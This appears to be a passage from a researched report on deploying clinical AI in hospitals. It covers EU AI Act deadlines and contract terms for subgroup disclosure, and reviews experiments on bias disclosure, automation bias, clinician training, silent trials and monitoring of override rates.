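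Neither article applies yet to medical AI. Duties for high-risk AI were due to begin in August 2026 for stand-alone systems and in August 2027 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. A set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI has postponed both dates. The amendments are now law, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

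| Kind of system | Medical example | Articles 13 and 14 apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk system | Software that sorts emergency patients by urgency | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in a product with its own safety law | Software that detects fractures on X-rays | August 2, 2028 |

Software for sorting patients can also be a medical device, so a hospital should ask the supplier which date it is working towards.

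Device makers lobbied for AI to be regulated under medical-device law alone. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, another law firm's analysis, reports that they failed, so most AI devices will have to comply with both medical-device law and the AI Act. The exception is a narrow class of low-risk devices whose makers certify them without an outside body. The European Commission can still limit the AI Act's application where device law already has similar requirements, according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, an EU notice of the Council's final approval.

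Until 2028, most European hospitals will rely on medical device law, which already requires instructions that give the intended purpose, remaining risks and warnings. It does not require subgroup results as Article 13 of the AI Act will, though the words "where appropriate" in that article leave providers some discretion. The Act as passed in 2024 also exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly. A hospital that signs a ten-year contract in 2027 could therefore use a system to which Article 13 never applies.

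### Putting disclosure in the contract

In the United States and Europe, a hospital that wants this information in 2027 will mostly have to ask for it in the purchase contract. Nonalgorithmic suggests making the 31 source attributes a contract term and requiring them again with every model update.

A list of attributes describes a product on the day of sale. Kelly's article adds the idea of promises that a supplier can be seen to keep or break. There are three: that the system's probabilities are reliable, that it works for the patients it is meant for, and that it shows more uncertainty when conditions change. Kelly had a professional understanding in mind rather than a legal document, so a hospital's lawyers would have to turn the promises into enforceable terms. They might start from something like this:

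| Promise | Evidence the supplier provides | What triggers action |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable probabilities | Calibration on this hospital's patients before launch and every six months | A statistically significant rise in calibration error |
| Works for the intended patients | Cases caught and missed in each agreed group, with intervals | A group's whole interval falls below the agreed minimum |
| Shows uncertainty after a change | Monthly share of results that the system withheld or marked as uncertain | A sudden jump, or no change after the hospital replaces a scanner and accuracy drops |

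The first trigger is Kelly's example, and the other two are illustrations. Kelly concedes that many of these measures have no accepted threshold, so the hospital and the supplier have to agree on figures. The contract should also state who must act and how soon, and let the hospital switch the system off without penalty during an investigation.

Contract discussions should also cover how the vendor is paid. In a Medicare pilot, AI systems help decide whether to approve treatments in advance, and the companies that run them earn part of their pay from the savings on denials. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the AI approved 62 percent of requests, and that the figure rose to 84 percent after clinicians reviewed the cases and reversed more than half of the AI's refusals. A sepsis alert has no such incentive built in, but a tool that recommends a drug or a scan might, and staff should know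 who gains when they follow its recommendations.

Small hospitals have little power to demand special terms. But for tools already in use, suppliers of certified software have had to provide the 31 attributes since January 2025. A hospital can save them before December 28, while the software still has to show them.

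## Testing whether disclosing bias improves clinicians' decisions

A hospital that has subgroup figures from a supplier may want to share them with clinicians, hoping they will allow for the model's weak points. A systematically biased model errs in a consistent direction for an identifiable group of patients, for example by missing pneumonia in older people. In principle, clinicians can correct such an error more easily than a random one because they can predict it, but researchers have hardly tested whether they do.

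### Four kinds of information

People use the word "transparency" for several kinds of information that help clinicians in different ways. In the invented example of subgroup results, the pneumonia model catches 80 percent of cases in adults under 75 but only 60 percent in patients aged 75 to 89. A hospital could tell clinicians about it in four ways:

| Kind of information | What the clinician might see | What the clinician still has to work out |
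|---|---|---|
| Explanation of one prediction | A heatmap of the X-ray areas that influenced the score | Whether those areas make medical sense, and what it means if they don't |
| General warning | "AI systems can be biased and make mistakes" | Which patients and which results to doubt |
| Figure for the patient's group | "Accuracy in patients aged 75 to 89: 84%" | Whether the errors are missed cases or false alarms |
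| Direction of the error | "Misses more pneumonia in patients aged 75 to 89" | How much to adjust |

We can learn little about one kind of information from evidence about another. Even if heatmaps fail to protect clinicians from a biased model, a plain sentence about the model's bias in older patients might still work.

### The argument for telling clinicians

*One Size Fits None* (2025) makes the case for disclosure. It argues that equal accuracy for every group may be out of reach, and that a biased model with clear warnings can still be useful, especially where clinicians have no other decision support. Subgroup figures could then guide clinicians on when to override the model. This argument has four premises:

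1. The clinician notices the information while deciding about a patient.
2. The clinician understands it.
3. The clinician knows which way to correct the result.
4. The clinician corrects it by about the right amount.

If four in five clinicians manage each step, only 41 percent manage all four. Some of the others will do nothing, and some will make a harmful correction.

Searches of PubMed and arXiv in late 2026 found no experiment in which researchers told clinicians outright that a model was biased, or how accurate it was for the patient's group, though one may exist. The available studies of clinicians tested explanations and the wording of advice, while the evidence on outright disclosure comes from lay participants.

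### Noticing a biased prediction

The main trial with clinicians is *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, which Jabbour and colleagues published in JAMA in 2023, before their experiment on withheld predictions. According to The Hospitalist, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states took part.

As in the later experiment, each clinician judged nine written cases of acute respiratory failure. They had no AI for the first two cases, an AI's predictions for the next six, and advice from an imaginary colleague for the last. Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) reports that the AI's predictions were systematically biased in three of the six cases. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see a heatmap with each prediction and 231 to see the prediction alone.

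The heatmaps were meant to make the bias easy to spot. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one model that rated pneumonia as highly likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Its heatmap highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs.

| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Correct diagnoses |
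|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 73% |
| Standard prediction | +2.9 | about 76% |
| Standard prediction and heatmap | +4.4 | about 77% |
| Biased prediction | −11.3 | about 62% |
| Biased prediction and heatmap | −9.1 | about 64% |

Healthcare Dive reports that heatmaps recovered 2.3 points of the loss from biased predictions, a gain that was not statistically significant. Even if the gain is real, it is only a fifth of the loss. Most of the loss came from clinicians diagnosing conditions the patients did not have.

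Many participants may not have known what to look for, since nearly 67 percent were unaware that AI models could be systematically biased. Awareness may have grown since the trial ended in January 2023. In *The Perceived Roles of AI in Clinical Practice*, a survey of 941 academic physicians, 62 percent were concerned that AI could replicate human biases. But the survey measured concern rather than awareness, and a doctor who worries about bias in general can still miss it in a heatmap.

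The trial is strong evidence against relying on heatmaps to reveal bias, but it did not test disclosure. Nobody told the clinicians, for example, that a model overestimated pneumonia in patients over 80. They had to infer the bias from the heatmaps, and each saw only three biased cases. The researchers suggested that a description in words might work better. They also noted that the participants were younger than average and answered a web survey rather than treating patients.

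### Understanding an explanation

Clinicians may notice an explanation and still misunderstand it. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which health professionals evaluated explanations. Of the studies that directly measured these outcomes, 25 of 33 reported improved understanding and 24 of 33 reported improved trust.

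Only six studies directly tested whether explanations made clinicians less likely to accept wrong AI results. Two reported a benefit, two reported harm, one had mixed results and one found no effect. In one study that reported harm, ten clinicians followed the AI 86 percent of the time, although the researchers had deliberately included cases it got wrong.

Clinicians' own judgment of how well they understand an explanation is unreliable. The review describes a study of 27 ophthalmologists who often overestimated how well they understood an AI's output. It also cites an eye-tracking experiment in which physicians paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe. Another experiment, with 92 radiologists, found that neither heatmaps alone nor heatmaps with added figures reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions.

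The two studies that reported a benefit used other kinds of explanation. One presented evidence for and against a diagnosis, and the other showed similar past cases. Ud Din and colleagues think these formats work because they make clinicians compare alternatives instead of looking passively at a highlighted area. That is plausible, but the studies had only 10 and 16 participants.

In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested a system that recommends insulin doses and lists the facts behind each one, such as recent blood sugar readings. Eight clinicians in China chose doses for 40 cases. Their doses differed from an expert panel's by an average of 1.14 units without AI, 1.01 with the recommended dose and 0.89 with the dose and its explanation. The improvement from 1.01 to 0.89 could be due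 to chance.

For ten cases, He and colleagues kept the system's sound dose recommendation but, without warning the clinicians, replaced its explanation with a nonsensical one made by shuffling the facts and their supposed effects. The benefit of the system shrank and in places reversed, especially for junior doctors. The study measured benefit with a score that combines accuracy and confidence, so part of the drop may reflect reasonable doubt about a strange explanation rather than worse dosing. With eight clinicians and ten cases, the result is only a warning sign, but it fits the JAMA trial, where a revealing explanation did not stop clinicians from following bad predictions.

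### Knowing which way to correct

A plain statement about a patient's group doesn't require clinicians to interpret a heatmap, but it has to specify what kind of error to expect. The table shows two ways the pneumonia model could be worse for patients aged 75 to 89. In each column, 200 of 1,000 breathless patients have pneumonia.

| | Adults under 75 | Aged 75 to 89, more missed cases | Aged 75 to 89, more false alarms |
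|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 60% | 80% |
| Specificity | 90% | 90% | 85% |
| Overall accuracy | 88% | 84% | 84% |
| Chance of pneumonia after an alert | 67% | 60% | 57% |
| Chance of pneumonia with no alert | 5% | 10% | 6% |

The figures for adults under 75 are the same as those for the first hospital in the earlier pneumonia example, where about 5 percent of patients without an alert had pneumonia. If sensitivity is 60 percent, the model misses 80 cases and gives no alert for 720 healthy patients, so 80 of the 800 patients without an alert, or 10 percent, have pneumonia. The absence of an alert is then much less reassuring, though an alert is still nearly as strong a sign of pneumonia as before.

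If the model raises more false alarms instead, the absence of an alert is almost as reassuring as it is in younger adults, but clinicians should be more sceptical of alerts. The figure "84 percent accurate in this age group" fits both situations, so clinicians can't tell from it which result to doubt.

A clinician who reacts to a disclosure of bias by distrusting every result could do harm. Suppose the model's problem is that it missed 80 cases, and clinicians respond by dismissing a quarter of its 200 alerts at random. They would reject 50 alerts, 30 of them correct, and find none of the missed cases.

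Telling people which way an AI is biased helps only if they understand it. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 lay participants to grant or deny parole to imaginary prisoners. In one condition, a chart showed how biased the AI was and which ethnic group it treated unfairly. Participants named the affected group correctly only 60 percent of the time.

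Daish and colleagues also report that the chart made decisions fairer. The average gap between a participant's accuracy for Black prisoners and for white prisoners was 26.6 percentage points without AI, 16.7 with AI and 11.1 with AI and the chart. But participants made 8, 16 and 32 decisions in these conditions, respectively, and gaps caused by chance shrink as the number of decisions grows. An unbiased person who is right 60 percent of the time would show average gaps of about 27, 19 and 14 points. The researchers ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the design would not distort their results, but these chance gaps are close enough to the reported ones to suggest that the chart may have had no effect on fairness.

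### Correcting by the right amount

Suppose a doctor orders a chest X-ray whenever the chance of pneumonia is above 8 percent. When the AI gives no alert, a patient aged 80 still has a 10 percent chance and needs the X-ray, but a patient aged 50 has a 5 percent chance and doesn't. The doctor could not tell these cases apart if told only that the AI "misses more pneumonia in older patients."

The right correction also depends on how common the disease is in the group. If 30 percent rather than 20 percent of breathless patients aged 75 to 89 have pneumonia, then 16 percent of those without an alert have it. The sensitivity in this subgroup is also uncertain, with a plausible range of 52 to 67 percent. At 20 percent prevalence, that range puts the chance of pneumonia without an alert between 8 and 12 percent.

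Few clinicians will do this calculation during a shift, and the survey by Morgan and colleagues suggests that many would get it wrong. The software can show the result instead:

> The system did not raise a pneumonia alert. It misses about 40 in 100 pneumonia cases in patients aged 75 to 89. Among patients with no alert, about 10 in 100 in this age group have pneumonia, compared with 5 in 100 younger adults. Alerts are nearly as reliable in this age group as in younger adults.

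This wording covers the direction and amount of the bias, but nobody knows yet whether it improves decisions. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) gives some reason for doubt. It reports an experiment in which 350 lay adults in the US judged whether people would repay small loans on time. The AI was biased against women, either directly or through the university they had attended, since some of the universities were women's colleges.

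After participants had judged ten applications, the researchers told them that the AI's approval rate for women was about 65 percent of its rate for men, and that the ratio should be at least 80 percent. Participants then judged ten more. Those who saw only the AI's predictions did not make fairer decisions after the disclosure, even when the screen showed each applicant's gender. Telling them which universities were linked to women made them rate the AI as less fair but did not significantly change their decisions.

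Disclosure worked better when each prediction came with a chart of the facts behind it. With both, decisions became fairer when the bias worked through universities. When it worked through gender, participants approved more women, but the gap between men and women did not narrow significantly. Without disclosure, the charts made decisions less fair, because participants approved fewer women. The charts may have helped people who had been told about the bias see where it applied, and may have made the AI's predictions more persuasive to people who had not.

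These results don't transfer easily to medicine. Goyal and colleagues measured fairness as equal approval rates, whereas a clinician should diagnose a disease more often in a group where it is more common. All participants also received some disclosure between the two rounds, so practice could explain part of the change. Still, the experiment is a counterexample to the idea that people will correct a bias once they know its direction and size.

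A general warning contains even less information, yet it sometimes reduces errors. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute (2026) ran three experiments in which lay participants classified coloured images of imaginary tissue samples. The AI was right about most samples but always wrong about one kind. The table shows how often participants misclassified that kind while the AI was on.

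| What warned participants read | Errors with the warning | Errors without it | Errors without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| "20% of the recommendations made by the AI are wrong" | 13% | 29% | – |
| AI can be biased and make mistakes | 17% | 30% | – |
| The same warning, in a new experiment | 32% | 35% | 4% |

The third experiment is the most informative because it includes people who worked without AI. The warning removed only about a tenth of the extra errors that the AI caused, and even that difference could be due to chance. It is unclear why the same message worked so much better in the second experiment.

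Vicente and Matute recommend stating an AI's error rate rather than its accuracy. In the first experiment, participants who read that 80 percent of recommendations were correct made errors on 20 percent of the critical samples, compared with 13 percent for those who read that 20 percent were wrong. But the difference was not statistically significant, so the evidence does not fully support the recommendation.

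The warnings in the first experiment did not make people worse at classifying the other samples. That is encouraging, but participants could do the task almost perfectly on their own, so they had little to lose by ignoring good advice. Clinicians may have much more to lose. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites controlled studies of AI second opinions in which ignoring the AI was a more common and more serious problem than following it too readily. If clinicians already reject too many correct results, a general warning could lead them to reject even more.

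The closest test of showing an accuracy figure for a patient's group is an experiment with laypeople by Behzad and colleagues. High accuracy figures for similar cases led participants to follow more of the wrong predictions. A reassuring figure for a patient's group can therefore make people more likely to accept the predictions that are still wrong.

### Changing how the advice is worded

A hospital may be able to weaken the influence of biased advice without disclosing the bias. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues tested this in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022), with 438 clinicians and 516 lay participants. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or call the police. They were told to call the police only if they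 thought the man might become violent.

The researchers randomly varied the man's race and religion. Some participants received no AI advice. Others saw advice from either an unbiased model or a language model that the researchers had trained to recommend the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. The advice was either an instruction, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help", or a description saying that the model had flagged the call for risk of violence. When the model did not recommend the police, people in the description groups saw no flag.

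The table gives the results for clinicians as odds ratios. A value of 1 means they treated the two groups alike, and a value above 1 means they called the police more often for the group named first.

| Comparison | No AI | Biased instruction | Biased description |
|---|---|---|---|
| African-American and white men | 0.84 | 1.54 | 1.12 |
| Muslim men and men whose religion was not mentioned | 0.85 | 1.49 | 0.79 |

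An odds ratio of 1.54 is a large effect. If clinicians called the police for 40 percent of white men, they would call them for about 51 percent of African-American men in the same situation. Lay participants were influenced in much the same way, so clinical experience offered little protection.

Clinicians showed no significant bias when given descriptions. Adam and colleagues conclude that descriptions leave people room to use their own judgement. The published intervals support a real difference between the two wordings for Muslim men, but the difference for African-American men could be due to chance. The effect on reliance is clearer, since a biased instruction to call the police nearly tripled the odds that a clinician would do so, while a biased descriptive flag had no detectable effect.

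Softer wording may also reduce the influence of good advice. With the unbiased model, an instruction to call the police multiplied the odds by 2.74 and a flag multiplied them by 1.57, although the difference could be due to chance. The experiment did not measure whether decisions were correct, so it can't show whether flags make reliance more appropriate or only reduce it. The biased model also recommended the police more often overall, which may have made its flags easier to dismiss.

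Many medical results are already descriptions, such as a risk score or a box on a scan. A hospital could still check whether its software turns a score into an instruction, for example by displaying "start antibiotics" instead of "high risk of pneumonia". Switching to the description is easy, but staff should compare decisions before and after the switch, including those about patients for whom the advice is right.

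### An experiment that would fill the gap

One or more hospitals could test disclosure by randomly assigning clinicians to see one of four versions of the same result. One version would show only the prediction. The other three would add either a general warning, the sensitivity for the patient's group, or the chance of disease in that group after an alert or no alert. Each clinician would record a decision before and after seeing the result.

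The cases should include patients from the affected group and from other groups, with both correct and wrong predictions for each. If a statement about older patients helps clinicians find more of the pneumonia the system missed, the researchers would also need to know whether clinicians started to dismiss correct alerts in older patients, or to doubt the system in younger patients, for whom it works well. A short quiz after the last case could test whether clinicians understood the statement. If they can name the affected group but not the type of error, the wording needs to change. If they can name both but their decisions stay the same, better wording may not help.

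The experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose clinicians who see only the prediction find pneumonia in 40 percent of the cases the model misses, and the researchers want an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 55 percent. They would need about 170 decisions on missed cases for each version, and more if each clinician contributes several, because one person's decisions tend to be alike. Several hospitals using the same product could manage this, though a single small department couldn't.

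### Correcting the model instead

Disclosing a bias leaves every clinician to correct the same error repeatedly. If the developer or the hospital can correct it once, that will usually be better.

The simplest correction is a lower alert threshold for the affected group. Suppose a lower threshold raises the pneumonia model's sensitivity in patients aged 75 to 89 from 60 to 80 percent but reduces its specificity from 90 to 75 percent. Among 1,000 such patients, the model would find 40 more cases but raise 120 more false alarms. To find as many cases at the original threshold, clinicians told about the bias would have to identify 40 of the 80 missed cases among the 800 patients with no alert. They might do so with fewer false alarms, but there is no evidence so far that they would find that many.

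Retraining can improve the model itself. Obermeyer and colleagues greatly reduced the bias in the care-management algorithm by changing what it predicted. A medical imaging model may use signs of age, sex or race as a shortcut to a diagnosis. *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023) reports that methods for removing such shortcuts narrowed the gaps between groups with little loss of accuracy when the test images came from the same source as the training images. The models that best balanced fairness and accuracy on those images often did not do so on images from other sources. A hospital therefore needs to test a corrected model on its own patients.

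*People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) describes another approach, a system that chooses among models built for particular groups and decides when a case needs a clinician. Clinicians then don't have to remember which groups the AI handles badly, though they still have to judge the cases it passes to them.

A hospital can't always correct a biased system, because the supplier may not let it change a threshold or the group may be too small to support a better model. The hospital can then stop using the system for that group or withhold the results that are most often wrong. If it keeps showing those results, it should tell clinicians about the problem, since they are responsible for the decision and can't allow for an error they don't know about. It should not count the warning as a safeguard until it has measured an improvement in their decisions.

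After a model's bias is corrected, the hospital also has to remove the old warning. If the model now catches 80 percent of cases in older patients but clinicians still assume it catches only 60 percent, they will order unnecessary tests. Vicente and Matute cite a study by Gaba and colleagues in which people were less likely to trust a fair model when it came with a warning about bias.

### What purchasers and auditors can do with the figures

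The weak evidence that disclosure helps clinicians at the bedside is a poor reason to stop requiring suppliers to disclose subgroup results. A purchasing committee has weeks to read them, can ask a statistician for help and doesn't have to adjust the AI's result for each patient.

Suppose two products both have an average sensitivity of about 78 percent, in tests where 10 percent of the pneumonia patients were aged 75 to 89:

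| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity under 75 | 80% | 78% |
| Sensitivity from 75 to 89 | 60% | 76% |
| Average in the supplier's test | 78% | 78% |
| Cases found per 1,000 in a hospital where 600 are aged 75 to 89 | 680 | 768 |

If the committee saw only the averages, it would see no difference between the products and might choose the cheaper one. The subgroup figures would let it choose Product B, which would find 88 more cases in every 1,000 without any clinician having to remember a warning.

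Purchasers often can't make this comparison. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, a review of radiology products, found that validation studies did not report basic facts about patients, such as age, sex and race or ethnicity. According to the review, better reporting would also let researchers combine results from several studies. A single author selected the studies, so the review may have missed some, but its findings agree with the audits of FDA summaries.

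Nobody seems to have tested whether committees choose better products when they have these figures. A committee could overlook the figures or give more weight to price. But its task is easier than the clinician's, because it can compare products directly and refuse to buy one that performs badly for its patients.

Auditors can use the same figures to find errors that are invisible in individual cases. A doctor who sees three older patients in a year whose pneumonia the model missed may blame bad luck. An auditor with records from ten hospitals can see that the model misses four in ten cases of pneumonia in older patients. The auditor can then require a correction and check whether it worked on new patients.

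## Training clinicians and checking reliance in daily use

Even with a good display and accurate subgroup figures, clinicians have to learn when to follow an AI system. A hospital can train them beforehand or let them learn from their patients' outcomes, but recent experiments suggest that neither is enough.

### When patients' outcomes contradict the AI

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) ran two online experiments, with 105 and 118 physicians, to test whether physicians notice from patient outcomes that an AI is wrong. Each physician saw 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI classified half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as not. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and learned at once whether the patient recovered.

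The AI's labels had no bearing on recovery. In the first experiment, 70 percent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 percent without it. In the second, the drug had no effect, and 70 percent recovered with or without it. Afterwards, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each type of patient from 0 to 100.

| | Given the drug, "high" and "low" sensitivity | Average rating, "high" and "low" | Correct rating for both |
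|---|---|---|---|
| Drug works equally well for everyone | 89% and 56% | 70 and 51 | 50 |
| Drug does nothing | 78% and 37% | 68 and 47 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the physicians chose to treat about 27 of the 30 "high" patients on average, so they saw what happened without the drug in only about three. A clinician who nearly always follows an AI has the same problem. But the physicians could compare treated patients with different labels, who recovered equally often. Random variation might have made one label look better to some physicians, but not to physicians on average.

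In the first experiment, neither physicians' attitudes to AI nor their opinion of this AI's reliability made a significant difference to how often they gave the drug. A trust questionnaire would therefore not have identified the physicians most likely to be misled.

Vinas and colleagues concede that following the AI may have been reasonable, since the physicians knew nothing about the disease and nobody told them whether the AI had been validated. This is a fair defence of their first few decisions, but it is less convincing after 60 patients, when they rated a useless drug at 68.

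### When people learn to correct a confidence score

In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) found much more learning. They showed 200 members of the public 50 predictions each, along with the AI's confidence scores. Participants said whether each prediction was right and immediately saw the answer. The AI was right half the time and the scores were the only useful clue, so participants had to work out what the scores meant.

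| The AI's confidence scores | Correct judgements, first ten cases | Last ten cases |
|---|---|---|
| Not shifted up or down | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (high scores mean probably wrong) | 42% | 69% |

The researchers describe this learning with a formula much like the one for recalibrating a model:

log odds that the AI is right, as the user sees it = b + w × log odds of the AI's confidence score

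Here b is the user's baseline trust and w is the weight the user gives to the score. After each answer, users adjust both in proportion to how surprised they are. When scores were too high, b fell from 0.62 to −1.9. At first, participants treated a score of 50 percent as a 65 percent chance that the AI was right, but by the end they treated it as a 13 percent chance.

Reversed scores were much harder. In the group given them, 44 percent of participants still got no more than 60 percent of the last 20 cases right, compared with under 15 percent in each of the other groups.

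The feedback probably explains much of the contrast with the physicians. Li and Steyvers told participants after every case whether the AI had been right. The physicians learned only whether a patient had recovered, which reveals little about the label. To discover the error, they had to track recoveries with and without the drug for both types of patient. They also had to treat patients, whereas the lay participants only had to judge the AI and earned a small bonus for doing it well. Profession is a less likely explanation, because Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern in an earlier study of lay people.

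Hospital work is closer to the physicians' task, and outcomes there often arrive weeks later. A hospital can make learning easier by having clinicians practice on past cases with known diagnoses. They see the patient's data and the AI's result, judge whether the result is right, and then see the correct diagnosis. Nobody knows how long the benefit would last, since Li and Steyvers tested people in a single session.

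Practice should include errors from the start, because seeing only correct suggestions prepares clinicians poorly for wrong ones. In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues described earlier, radiologists first saw ten correct suggestions, and many then accepted wrong ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* explains that the first ten were included to establish the system's credibility. The experiment had no group that skipped those cases, so we can't tell how much they contributed to the later mistakes.

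### What training has not prevented

Qazi and colleagues tested physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. Their 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, randomly divided 44 physicians in Pakistan into two equal groups. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group received the recommendations unaltered, while the other received a set in which the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six.

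Reviewers scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians given unaltered advice averaged 84.9 percent, compared with 73.3 percent for those whose advice included errors, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1 percent in the group given errors. If the errors did harm only in the three cases that contained them, they lowered adjusted scores in those cases by about 28 points.

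Physicians in the trial were still susceptible to wrong advice after 20 hours of training. Every participant had received the training, so the trial could not measure whether it helped, and untrained physicians might have done worse. The trial also had no group working without AI, so part of the gap may have arisen because physicians lacked good advice in three cases rather than because they believed bad advice.

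Changing the display can help physicians who are already trained in AI. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial with 72 such physicians, again used six cases, with errors planted in three. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher. Because it saw both additions, their separate effects are unknown. The rating models may also detect planted errors more easily than mistakes they would make themselves.

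Explaining a confidence score doesn't ensure that clinicians use it. Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, gave eight French pathologists a tutorial and a written guide before they examined 115 throat biopsies with an AI. The AI helped them find more invasive cancers overall. But in 19 readings, both the AI and the pathologist missed one. These readings came from six slides, and the AI had displayed low confidence on all six. In five of the readings, the pathologist had found the cancer when working without the AI. Less experienced pathologists followed the most seriously wrong predictions.

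Familiarity with decision support may help somewhat. In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians who had used it before coped better when an AI withheld predictions, though the two groups differed in other ways too. A hospital should treat its own training course as untested until it has compared trained and untrained staff on new cases, including some where the AI is wrong.

### Running the system silently

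Before clinicians see any results, the hospital should run the system on current patients with the output hidden, so that the predictions can't change the outcomes used to check them. McCradden, London and colleagues call this a silent trial in *Artificial intelligence in context* (2025). It is also called a shadow trial or silent evaluation.

For six months in 2024, Great Ormond Street Hospital in London checked a model that predicts how long children with heart disease will stay in hospital. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports that the software stored a prediction for each of 1,052 admissions, and the researchers compared these predictions with the actual lengths of stay, month by month.

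*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* examined 75 silent trials. Nearly all reported technical measures such as AUROC, but far fewer verified the output against clinical findings at the site. The review found no formal guidelines for such trials, a gap that Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes as concerning.

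The hospital therefore has to write its own plan. It should state who will decide each patient's true diagnosis, and what calibration and subgroup performance would be good enough. The length of the trial depends on how many patients have the disease. If 20 breathless patients arrive each day and 5 percent have pneumonia, the hospital will see about 30 cases a month. Collecting the 200 cases suggested earlier for a calibration curve would take nearly seven months.

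A silent trial can also help the hospital choose settings. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes one in the British health service that was used to configure the software and prepare its safety documents. But *High Time for Pathology AI* points out that a hospital can't directly establish whether a system saves time or changes clinical decisions while its results are hidden from clinicians.

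### Piloting the display and going live

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail how clinicians at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, used AI Consult, a language-model tool that checks their notes for possible mistakes. Penda audited 100 random cases from the first version and found no unsafe advice. But clinicians used the tool in only about 60 percent of visits, and often ignored correct advice.

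The second version runs in the background and shows green, yellow or red. A clinician must open a red alert before continuing. Testing with staff exposed problems that a silent trial would probably have missed. In one design, advice arrived as the patient left for the pharmacy. By then the clinician had already explained the plan and found it awkward to change. Dismissing one red alert could trigger another. The tool also gave too many red alerts for gaps in the patient's history, so Penda relaxed that rule.

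Penda then gave the tool to about half its clinicians and compared 39,849 visits. Independent physicians who reviewed the records found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. The effect grew after Penda began actively encouraging clinicians to use the tool. In follow-up calls, 3.8 percent of patients in the AI group and 4.3 percent in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Several of the researchers work for Penda or for OpenAI, which makes the underlying model.

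In daily use, the share of visits in which the AI group's first result was red fell from 45 to 35 percent. Korom and colleagues think clinicians learned to avoid the mistakes behind the alerts. That is plausible, but missing vital signs also set off red alerts, so some of the fall may be due to fuller notes rather than better decisions.

### Why an override rate is not enough

Once a system is live, the easiest figure to collect is how often clinicians override it. In this invented example, 70 of every 100 alerts are correct, and two wards each dismiss 20:

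| Per 100 alerts | Ward A | Ward B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts followed | 68 | 56 |
| Correct alerts dismissed | 2 | 14 |
| Wrong alerts followed | 12 | 24 |
| Wrong alerts dismissed | 18 | 6 |

Wards A and B both override 20 percent of their alerts. Ward A's staff are good at spotting false alerts, but Ward B's staff do no better than if they dismissed alerts at random.

A falling override rate is just as ambiguous. *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* presents a drop from 88 to 33 percent as a substantial improvement, but the rate would also fall if clinicians accepted more wrong results.

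High acceptance can also be appropriate. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians initially disagreed with an AI about 499 images of the ear. They adopted its answer for 395 of them, and 379 of those final diagnoses were right. They rejected its answer for the other 104, and only 33 of those final diagnoses were right.

In *We want them to trust us, but can we trust them?*, Saleska, Van Vleck and colleagues (2026) compared physicians' responses to alerts with what happened to the patients. The alerts identify hospital patients at high risk of dying, to prompt a conversation about the goals of their care. Physicians disagreed with 15.7 percent of the 1,830 alerts they answered. Their agreement was a weak predictor of death within 30 days, about as good as raising the alert threshold from 25 to 50 percent (AUROC of 0.55 to 0.57). All these patients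 already had high risk scores, which makes them hard to tell apart. But when physicians agreed with an alert, the patient was much more likely to have a recorded conversation about goals of care or a referral to palliative care. An override could therefore affect a patient's care even though it was a weak indicator of the patient's risk.

For every result, the log should record the score, the software version, what the screen displayed, the clinician's decision and reason, and the eventual outcome. It has to cover accepted results and a sample of patients without alerts, or the hospital won't see the errors that clinicians followed or the cases that everyone missed. The hospital also can't tell whether the AI changed a clinician's mind unless clinicians sometimes record their own view before seeing the result, as in the reliance test described earlier.

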